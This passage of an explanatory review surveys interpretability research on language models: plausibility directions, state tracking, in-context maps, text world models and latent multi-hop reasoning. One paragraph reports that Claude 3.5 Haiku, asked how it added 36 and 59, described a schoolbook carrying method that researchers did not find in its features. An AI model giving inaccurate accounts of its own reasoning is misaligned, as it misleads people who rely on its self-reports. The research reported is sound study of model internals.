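To find the direction that separates two categories, they collected pairs of sentences that differ only in the crucial word. They recorded the activations at each sentence's full stop, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over all pairs:

v = average of (h₁ − h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the more and less plausible sentences, respectively. For a new pair, the sentence whose activation has the larger weighted sum under v should be the more plausible one. The researchers found the directions using one dataset and tested them on three others, in GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with up to 13 billion weights.

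In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions did at least as well as picking the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. Even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, they were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* Results in smaller models were mixed. Inconceivable events were the easiest to separate from the rest, and this ability appeared in smaller models, in earlier layers and earlier in training. The ability to tell improbable events from impossible ones appeared last.

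The tests included pairs designed to defeat simple word associations. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so averaging static word vectors gives the same result for both. In another pair, a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. The word "microscope" is more closely associated with research, but only the traveller could fund it. Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on pairs like the second, while the new directions were reliable on both kinds.

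The directions also reflected disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence along three of them and fitted a simple model to predict how people would classify it, always testing on a sentence left out of the fitting. For one dataset, in which people judged whether events were possible, they give these examples from Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights:

| Someone is about to stay awake for … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
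|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

### Causes, or what people write about them?

Michael Lepori, who led the study, told Brown University that it gives some evidence that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The direction for impossible events supports this because it generalised between datasets. The researchers found it using violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and it also worked for violations of biology, such as being born with wings. Rarity is also an unlikely explanation, because they estimate that the original sentences of all four kinds are about equally frequent in text.

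But text also shows how people describe impossible events, not just how often they mention them. Writers put winged babies in myths and fires that cool things in fantasy, and call them magical or absurd. A model could learn to recognise the kinds of event that people treat this way without representing why fire doesn't cool a drink. Similarly, it could reject "The laptop bought the teacher" by learning that the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation. This takes more than averaging word vectors, but it doesn't require knowing what would happen in the situation described.

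The interventions in this study are inconclusive. Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two models' activations as the models completed sentences. When completing a sentence about what someone used to fix a car, Gemma 2 normally suggested a hammer or a screwdriver. With the direction for improbable events it suggested a rubber band, with the one for impossible events a broken mirror, and with the one for inconceivable events a smile. Other completions fitted their categories less well, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Overall, the unmodified model assigned progressively lower probabilities to the completions for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. But the study compared the interventions only with no intervention, and adding a random direction of the same size might also have made the text stranger.

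Lepori and colleagues suggest testing the directions on sentences that break different physical laws, to find out which constraints a model has encoded. A further test would change the laws, using a passage that describes a world in which fire cools whatever it touches. The model should then rate chilling a drink with fire as probable and boiling water over a fire as impossible. A model that had only learned which events people usually call impossible would get both wrong, unless it could also use the passage to update its account of how that world works.

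## Can a transformer keep track of a changing situation?

To follow a recipe, a story or a computer program, a reader has to keep track of the situation as it changes. The eggs go into the bowl, the key moves from the drawer to a pocket, and a variable takes a new value. A recurrent network can make one update per token for as long as the text continues. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't do this, just as Othello-GPT could not update its board move by move. A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, but not within a single forward pass.

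### Eight swaps in three rounds

A system can work out the final state without updating it after every event. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone makes eight swaps. A spectator would follow the cups one swap at a time, but one can also work out the combined effect of two consecutive swaps without knowing where any cup is.

We can write a rearrangement as five digits, which give, for each position, the position its cup came from. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 is then 21345. Each round combines neighbouring results in pairs:

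| Stage | Results |
|---|---|
| Swapped positions | 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 1–4, 3–5, 1–2, 2–4, 3–4 |
| Round 1 | 23145, 52314, 21543, 14235 |
| Round 2 | 53124, 24153 |
| Round 3 | 32541 |

The first result of round 2 combines 23145 with 52314. In 52314, the first position gets its cup from position 5, which had kept its cup in 23145, so the combined result starts with 5. The second position keeps its cup, which had come from position 3, so the next digit is 3. The final result, 32541, puts the cups in the order C, B, E, D, A, the same order we get by making the swaps one by one.

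Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so 1,024 swaps need 10 rounds and a million need 20. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can use this method for any finite automaton, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of tokens.

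In the transformer version, attention fetches a result from an earlier position, and the feed-forward block combines it with the result at the current position. After round 1, the position of the eighth swap holds the combined effect of the last two swaps. After round 2 it holds the effect of the last four, and after round 3 the effect of all eight. A probe for the current order of the cups would therefore fail at this position until the last round, even though the earlier rounds had computed parts of the answer.

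A practical weakness of the proof is that the network's width has to grow with the number of states. This is no problem for a few cups, but Othello has far more board positions than any network has weights. A network that tracks an Othello board must use regularities of the game that the general method does not use.

### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Some automata need even fewer layers. For example, if each press of a switch turns a lamp on or off, the lamp's state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even. A single transformer layer can compute this, because attention can take in all the presses at once and the feed-forward block can determine whether their number is odd or even. Liu and colleagues also found a two-layer solution for tracking someone who steps left and right in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor or the sequence of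 steps.

More generally, they proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for every *solvable* automaton, one that can be broken down into counters and simple memories. The automaton for tracking three cups is solvable, but the one for five is not.

The argument that five cups are harder compares transformers with circuits made of gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but the number of layers may not. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than such a circuit, provided that it stores its numbers with limited precision. Researchers usually assume that the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied the limits of these "log-precision" transformers in 2023.

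In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a larger class, the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If a log-precision transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could track five cups through sequences of every length, the shallow circuits could solve every problem in this larger class. Researchers conjecture that the circuits can't, which would mean that no such transformer exists, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

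This limit has little bearing on texts of ordinary length. Even if each round took several layers, a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, would have enough for thousands of swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a large model might lose track of a short story, and it doesn't address whether training finds a good solution.

### Shortcuts that training finds

Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 tokens from 19 automata, including the five cups. For every automaton, the best model from 20 training runs predicted the states of new sequences with more than 99 per cent accuracy. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise. But training was unstable, and some models got worse as it continued.

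The solutions were also less reliable on sequences unlike those used in training. One transformer learned the lamp problem from sequences in which each token had a 50% chance of being a switch press. A 100-token sequence of this kind nearly always contains between 35 and 65 presses. The transformer became less accurate when the number of presses was unusual, as one would expect if it counted them and had learned which of the familiar counts were odd numbers. Its accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, which updates its state after every token, remained perfectly accurate in both tests. The transformer did too when the researchers trained it to write out the intermediate states and favour recent tokens.

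So a method that is correct in principle can behave like a heuristic when the network has learned only part of it. The lamp is always either on or off, and both states occur in training. But the network also introduced a count, and many values of that count are rare in training.

### Two learned ways to follow a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside networks to see which method they had learned. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict the arrangement of three or five objects after each step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, while others started with random weights.

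Each model they examined in detail used one of two methods. One is the pairwise combination described above, which they call the associative algorithm. The other begins with *parity*, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce an arrangement. Parity is easy to compute by counting, as in the lamp problem, and it rules out half the possible arrangements. With five cups, knowing that eight swaps were made leaves 60 of the 120 arrangements. The network then identifies the correct one using a version of pairwise combination.

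To tell the methods apart, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, for all positions up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the example with eight swaps, the first swap affects the answer through position 2 after round 1, position 4 after round 2 and position 8 after round 3. So the stretch that has to be restored should double with each round if the network uses pairwise combination, but grow by only one position per layer if it updates the state one step at a time.

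The result is different in networks that start with parity, because information about parity reaches the last position early and restoring the earlier positions after that point can't correct it. When changing the first rearrangement had altered the parity, these networks recovered the rest of the answer but predicted an arrangement with the wrong parity.

Linear probes divided the networks into the same two groups. A probe could read parity from fairly early layers in the networks that start with parity, but only at the last layer or not at all in the others, even though the arrangement became readable. An arrangement determines its parity, so the information was still present in those networks, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. The networks that start with parity also had early attention heads that attended to the odd rearrangements, whose count determines parity.

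Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating and no network that solved the whole problem in a fixed number of layers, although this is possible for three objects. They caution that their tests can rule methods out but can't prove that a network exactly follows either of the two remaining methods.

Networks that used only pairwise combination generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In networks that started with parity, predictions of parity remained correct at lengths where predictions of the full arrangement had begun to fail. The size of the network made little difference to which method it learned, but its design and earlier training mattered:

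| Network and earlier training | Method it learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without training on text | Each method about half the time |
| Pythia, trained on text | Usually pairwise combination |
| Pythia, starting from random weights | Usually parity first |
| Either design, trained first to predict only parity | Parity first |
| Either design, trained first on artificial documents with recurring topics | Pairwise combination |

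Even the order of the training examples could change how a network learns to track a state. Two networks with the same design and the same accuracy on sequences of familiar lengths may therefore track a state differently, and only one may stay accurate on longer sequences.

These networks received the correct state after every step, which ordinary text doesn't supply. Language models still track some of what happens in texts. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found information about the described situation in models' activations. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that large models could solve tracking problems, such as working out what each of several boxes contains. Models sometimes reuse existing mechanisms when they learn a related task, so they may track situations in text by similar methods, but Li and colleagues leave this open.

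### A map that the model doesn't use

A model may also need to learn the layout of a situation from the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models the sequence of words visited on a long random walk over it. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had shown in 2025 that, after a long enough walk, a model's activations for the words come to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, which have between 4 and 27 billion weights.

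They then tested whether the models could use the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed an unstated rule, such as "the second word is two rows below the first", and the model had to complete a new pair. The two words in each pair were never next to each other in the walk, so the model couldn't find the answer by copying a neighbour.

The best results were only about 40 per cent, on a four-by-four grid, where simple guessing strategies would score 33 per cent. For the two-row rule, the prompt contained six complete pairs and the first word of a seventh, which together use 13 of the 16 words. No word occurs twice, so a model could get that score by guessing among the remaining three. For the one-row rule, it could do so by choosing a random neighbour from the walk.

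The models could learn the rule itself, since some scored above 75 per cent on the small grid when the prompt listed each word with its coordinates. The activations for words in the example pairs reflected the grid less accurately than those for the same words during the walk, so the models apparently failed because the layout didn't carry over well to the part of the prompt where they needed it.

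In a simpler test, the models only had to name a word that could come next in the walk. They did this reliably when they could continue the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. The activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if it can be read from the activations but plays no causal role in the response. They infer that the models' representations are inert from the models' failures, but they didn't change the representations to see whether the answers changed. A representation could affect a model's answers without making them correct, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the models use these representations poorly than that they don't use them at all.

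They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out reasoning before they answer. Some of these models did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models they checked scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually recognised a grid of the right size.

### Demonstrations that make the map useful

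Matsutani and colleagues kept the two-step rule and added complete demonstrations to the prompt. Each demonstration contained a random walk, example pairs and the correct answer to a final question. Each also placed the words, here fruits, differently on the grid, so a model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier grid.

Providing up to 32 demonstrations raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models on all five layouts tested, and models from other families improved too. GPT-6.1-Terra, told to answer without explanation, scored over 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations helped even when they used a different type of layout from the question.

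The demonstrations changed which directions in activation space encoded the layout, but they did not improve the map itself. Probes recovered the layout of the final walk about equally well with and without them, and the relative positions of the words hardly changed. The fruits in the example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the layout degraded, also came to reflect it better.

The researchers tested whether the models used the map by removing the directions that encoded it and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. The table gives the average fall in the log probability of the correct answer for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on a four-by-four grid.

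| Prompt | Map removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 demonstrations | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Removing the map did less harm than removing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but twice as much when there were 16. The gap shifted in this direction in all 15 combinations of three models and five layouts, and the shift was statistically significant in 12.

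But in this example, removing the map did no more harm with demonstrations than without them. The gap changed because random removals did less harm. On this measure, random removals did less harm with demonstrations in all 15 cases, while removing the map did more harm in only eight. When the researchers measured the percentage fall in probability instead, removing the map tended to do more harm with demonstrations. The results are reasonable evidence that, with demonstrations, the models rely more on the map relative to other information, but weaker evidence that they use it more in absolute terms.

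Much of the improvement also came from ruling out words already used. Shuffling the final walk destroyed the information about the layout, but the Qwen3 models stayed nearly as accurate. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse with a shuffled walk, so they must have used something about its order. Even when only predictions among the three remaining words were counted, accuracy was above the one third expected from guessing, and in the larger models it rose substantially with more demonstrations.

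The two studies are compatible. Both used essentially the same prompt without demonstrations, and the models did poorly on it each time. Lepori and colleagues also tried adding three solved examples, without success, but their examples all used the same arrangement of words. A map can therefore have little effect on the answer with one prompt and contribute to it with another. The remaining disagreement is about how much the second study shows, since a model that needs many solved examples before it can use a layout doesn't yet have the flexible ability that the first study tested for.

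### Predicting the next state in words

Tracking a situation is more useful if a model can also predict what an action would do to it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in five text environments. A separate agent, also a language model, chose an action such as opening a drawer, and the model under test had to predict the environment's reply and whether the task was complete. The researchers compared commercial models, prompted with three examples, with a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment. The table shows how often the whole prediction was exactly right.

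| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 49.4% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 44.3% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 79.1% |
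| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Part of the gap comes from wording. Fine-tuning teaches a model the game's phrases as well as its rules. A model that correctly predicts an open drawer with a pencil in it is marked wrong if it phrases this differently from the game, so the researchers note that exact matching underestimates accuracy in TextWorld. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model also received a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to guess what was in a closed drawer.

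A tougher test let an agent complete a whole task inside the fine-tuned model's imagined environment, then replayed its actions in the real one. The researchers divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's usual success rate:

consistency = success of replayed actions / success when acting in the real environment

For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the average over seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, so small errors did not usually build up into failure. The fine-tuned models also did well in ALFWorld when the rooms were of a new type or had a new layout, which suggests they had learned more than the details of particular houses. But the measure counts only completed tasks, so an imagined environment could get many details wrong without affecting the result. The study also didn't examine the models' activations.

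Performance was worse when agents behaved unlike GPT-4o, the agent in the training data. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, consistency in SciWorld fell to 0.70. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on the same amount of interaction data from four different agents, instead of GPT-4o alone, raised consistency from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude.

In WebShop, average consistency was only 0.67. Search results depend on the shop's catalogue, which isn't in the conversation, so even a model that remembered every earlier step would have to invent products. When the imagined session started with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of GPT-4o's failure therefore came from missing information about the shop, not from losing track of earlier steps.

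Even this imperfect model helped the agent check a purchase before making it. If the model predicted that buying the chosen item would fail the task, the agent kept shopping. With at most two checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 32.4 per cent and GPT-5's from 51.0 to 53.3 per cent. Allowing up to 50 checks helped GPT-4o further, but reduced GPT-5's gain to half a percentage point. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations that the model predicts less well.

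## How do transformers reason within a single forward pass?

A model that writes out what happens after someone opens a drawer can build on the words it has already written. In latent reasoning, however, the model has to reason before it writes the first word of the answer. It computes an intermediate result, such as Texas, and uses it to compute another, such as its capital, Austin, within one forward pass.

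A model could answer a multi-step question correctly by recalling one stored association instead of reasoning. For example, a model that has often read "Dallas" near "Austin" could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without representing Texas. To tell reasoning from recall, researchers have to find the intermediate result in the activations, change it and see whether the answer changes to match.

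### Adding on a clock

The most thoroughly understood case is a very small one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. It had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock.

Each hour on a clock face covers 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is the position of 3. A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and add two angles by multiplying:

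cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The pair for 8 is (−0.50, −0.87) and the pair for 7 is (−0.87, −0.50). The formulas give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and (0, 1) is the pair for 90 degrees.

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, so a little noise could tip the balance. A second dial that turns 150 degrees per hour helps to separate them:

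| Candidate answer | 30° dial | 150° dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads the next-best answer by 1 instead of 0.13. The real network used a handful of such dials. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the waves in its weights and showed that the formulas closely matched the activity of its neurons. When they removed the dials, the network failed, but removing the other frequencies from its output did no harm.

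The network first memorised its training examples, and much later it quite suddenly began to get new sums right. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this pattern, known as grokking, and cite evidence that a network's complexity rises while it memorises and falls just as it starts to generalise. A complete table for this task would have 12,769 entries, and the dials replace it with one rule. Mitchell asks for this kind of compression in a world model, though this network had only a single, perfectly regular task.

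### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models have to learn arithmetic from the sums that appear in text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The paper describes the model's activity in terms of features, units that each respond to a recognisable pattern.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes in parallel. One produces an estimate, in which a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

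The model uses the same piece of arithmetic for several purposes, as expected of a general skill. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

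When Claude was asked how it had added the numbers, its output gave the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in the features.

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Llama 3 and other open models, and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that models of similar size represent numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argued that the models add these numbers using a version of the clock method.

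These accounts are largely compatible, since the helix describes how a model stores numbers and the heuristics describe what its neurons do with them. For example, the heuristic "the answer ends in 5" also describes a position on a circle with ten places. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons together carry out one rule or many separately learned ones. If a model's training included no examples of adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, the model could still add them by rotation, but not by looking up the pair in a learned table.

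Claude's feature for 6 and 9 looks like a table entry. However, the method that found it describes activity using units that are rarely active, so the method might split a smooth rotation into what look like separate entries.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas when it completes the sentence about Dallas. It has four steps:

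1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from 30 million features that are mostly inactive at any moment and often easy to interpret.
2. Run the replacement on the prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output. Discard the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.
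4. Return to the original model, suppress or activate a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut through simple association, and both routes contribute to the answer.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most informative test, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Association with Dallas can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and only the intermediate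 features representing the state had changed. Some swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

The method can also find features whose result is used in a later step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9". Other features detect that the calculation continues, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

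### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same model also prepares for words it will write several tokens later. Asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed earlier words in the line. When the researchers activated either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the couplet about the carrot, a similar edit had no effect at any token except the line break.

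This is a plan in a limited sense. The model represents a future word and chooses the words before it to fit, but the experiment doesn't show that it compares the consequences of different lines. Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the replacement model may lack the features to show it.

### What the replacement leaves out

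The replacement model copies where each attention head attends but doesn't explain why. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", an important part of the computation changes where heads attend, and the diagram can't show how. The diagram also leaves the error terms unexplained and may include pathways that the original model doesn't have. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on how their edits change the original model's output. Some of the predicted changes to other features follow automatically from how they make the edits.

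"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas experiment shows that two-step reasoning can happen in a forward pass, but these selected case studies can't show how common it is.

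### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Measuring how often models reason this way requires questions they can't answer by association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions like "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model might answer "the United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in training text. On the remaining questions, models did much better when the intermediate answer was a country than when it was a year.

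In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which can't have appeared together in earlier training. They then asked the models questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. The successes are strong evidence of latent reasoning, but the failures show that learning two facts separately doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them.

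Failures are common with real facts as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two older open models on questions that required up to four facts. Their counts make it possible to work out how often each model answered the full question correctly when it had answered every component question correctly:

| Facts to combine | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion weights |
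|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% | 59% |
| Three | 27% | 41% |
| Four | 19% | 41% |

These rates may overstate latent reasoning, because the test didn't exclude questions that a model could answer by association.

One explanation for the failures is that an intermediate result can arrive too late to be used. For example, a 12-layer network might store the capitals of states in layers 5 to 8. For Dallas, it could identify "Texas" by layer 4 and retrieve "Austin" in the next layers. For a little-known town, it might not identify "Texas" until layer 9, after the layers that store the capitals have already run. A conventional program could run the lookup again, but a transformer can't return to an earlier layer in the same forward pass.

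Eden Biran and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024. They took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. Some wrong answers became correct, which suggests that the network had computed the intermediate result, but in too late a layer to use it. If a model writes "Texas" before answering, it can start again from the first layer with the state's name already in the text.

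Questions with more steps are harder to fit into this account. Liu and colleagues transplanted activations into a second prompt to see which entities the model could name from them. For four-fact questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject's token, at layer 5.6. If the steps ran in order, the intermediate entity should become readable first. They found no such reversal in two-fact questions.

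They propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including some about the answer, and that later attention layers select from them. When they disrupted activations in early layers, the probability of the correct answer fell, so the early information seems to contribute to the answer. But the early information about the answer could come from association, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The result is evidence against a strict sequence of steps, but it doesn't show that the model works out four-step answers in the first few layers.

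### Recent measurements

At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent commercial models could answer many two-step questions and some three-step ones without writing any reasoning. GPT-4 had failed most of these questions. On four-step questions, the recent models still did about as well as chance. He used questions about real facts and tried to exclude ones that models could guess. The strongest models also did better when he repeated the question or added meaningless tokens after it. The extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers.

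The older failures therefore didn't reveal a fixed limit on combining two known facts, but the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of problem. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests open models with about 30 billion weights on logic problems whose rules are in the prompt. For example, if kind people are patient, patient people are calm, and Ann is kind, concluding that Ann is calm takes two steps. On one of two sets of problems, models that had to answer directly did no better than guessing when a problem needed two or more steps. On the other set, their accuracy fell below 70 per cent when a problem needed more than two steps. Some of the same models, such as Qwen, did well when they could write out their reasoning.

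These models are much smaller than the best commercial ones, and the prompt gave them only one worked example. They also had to pick out the relevant rules from the prompt, whereas the questions about real facts let a model use associations it had learned in training. The results are compatible with models getting better at combining familiar facts but still struggling to apply new rules repeatedly in a single pass.

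### Swapping a spider for an ant

For the Dallas experiment, the researchers had to train a replacement for part of the model, then interpret and group the features that mattered most for that prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for intermediate results in a simpler way. The idea is that a model might reason silently with the same representations it would use to output the words.

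To find these representations, they measured what happens to the final layer when an activation at an earlier layer changes very slightly. They included the effects on later tokens and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream / change in the residual stream at the chosen layer)

J is a table of numbers because each number in the earlier activation can affect every number in the final one. Combined with the model's output weights, J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on one particular text. The researchers named their method the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call such a table of small effects a Jacobian.

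Researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of 5 and 0.2 would become 0.2 and 5. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

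Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answers themselves took effect later in the network, by about 17 per cent of its depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained something of the answer, "8".

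The intermediate results of longer calculations also appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top token was first "21", then "42" a few layers later, and finally the answer, "49". This fits step-by-step reasoning better than Liu and colleagues' findings for older models do, though models have fewer useful associations to draw on in arithmetic than in questions about people and places.

### How much reasoning passes through these directions?

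A swap can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as the earlier example of a misleading patch showed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into a small part that a few lens directions could describe and a much larger remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

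| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens directions | 60% |
| The part described by lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held at their original strengths | 6% |

The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in the representation but most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by changing the lens directions in later layers. So a probe trained to find "spider" could be very accurate while mostly reading information that has little effect on the answer.

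The researchers compare these directions to a *global workspace*, a neuroscience proposal that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. In Claude, about 25 of the directions are typically active together, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Different parts of the network can use the same direction. For example, swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 gave the expected answer, or 101 with swaps at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Claude may calculate with small numbers some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

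### What stays outside

Much of Claude's processing doesn't depend on these directions. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and then named the language, named a famous author who wrote in it, or continued the text. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the first answer to "French" and the second from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable with the lens in all three tasks, so the continuation is another example of a model carrying information that it doesn't use for the task.

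The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The most extensive removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging a text's sentiment or finding an answer in a passage, and a milder version left most predictions of ordinary text unchanged. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

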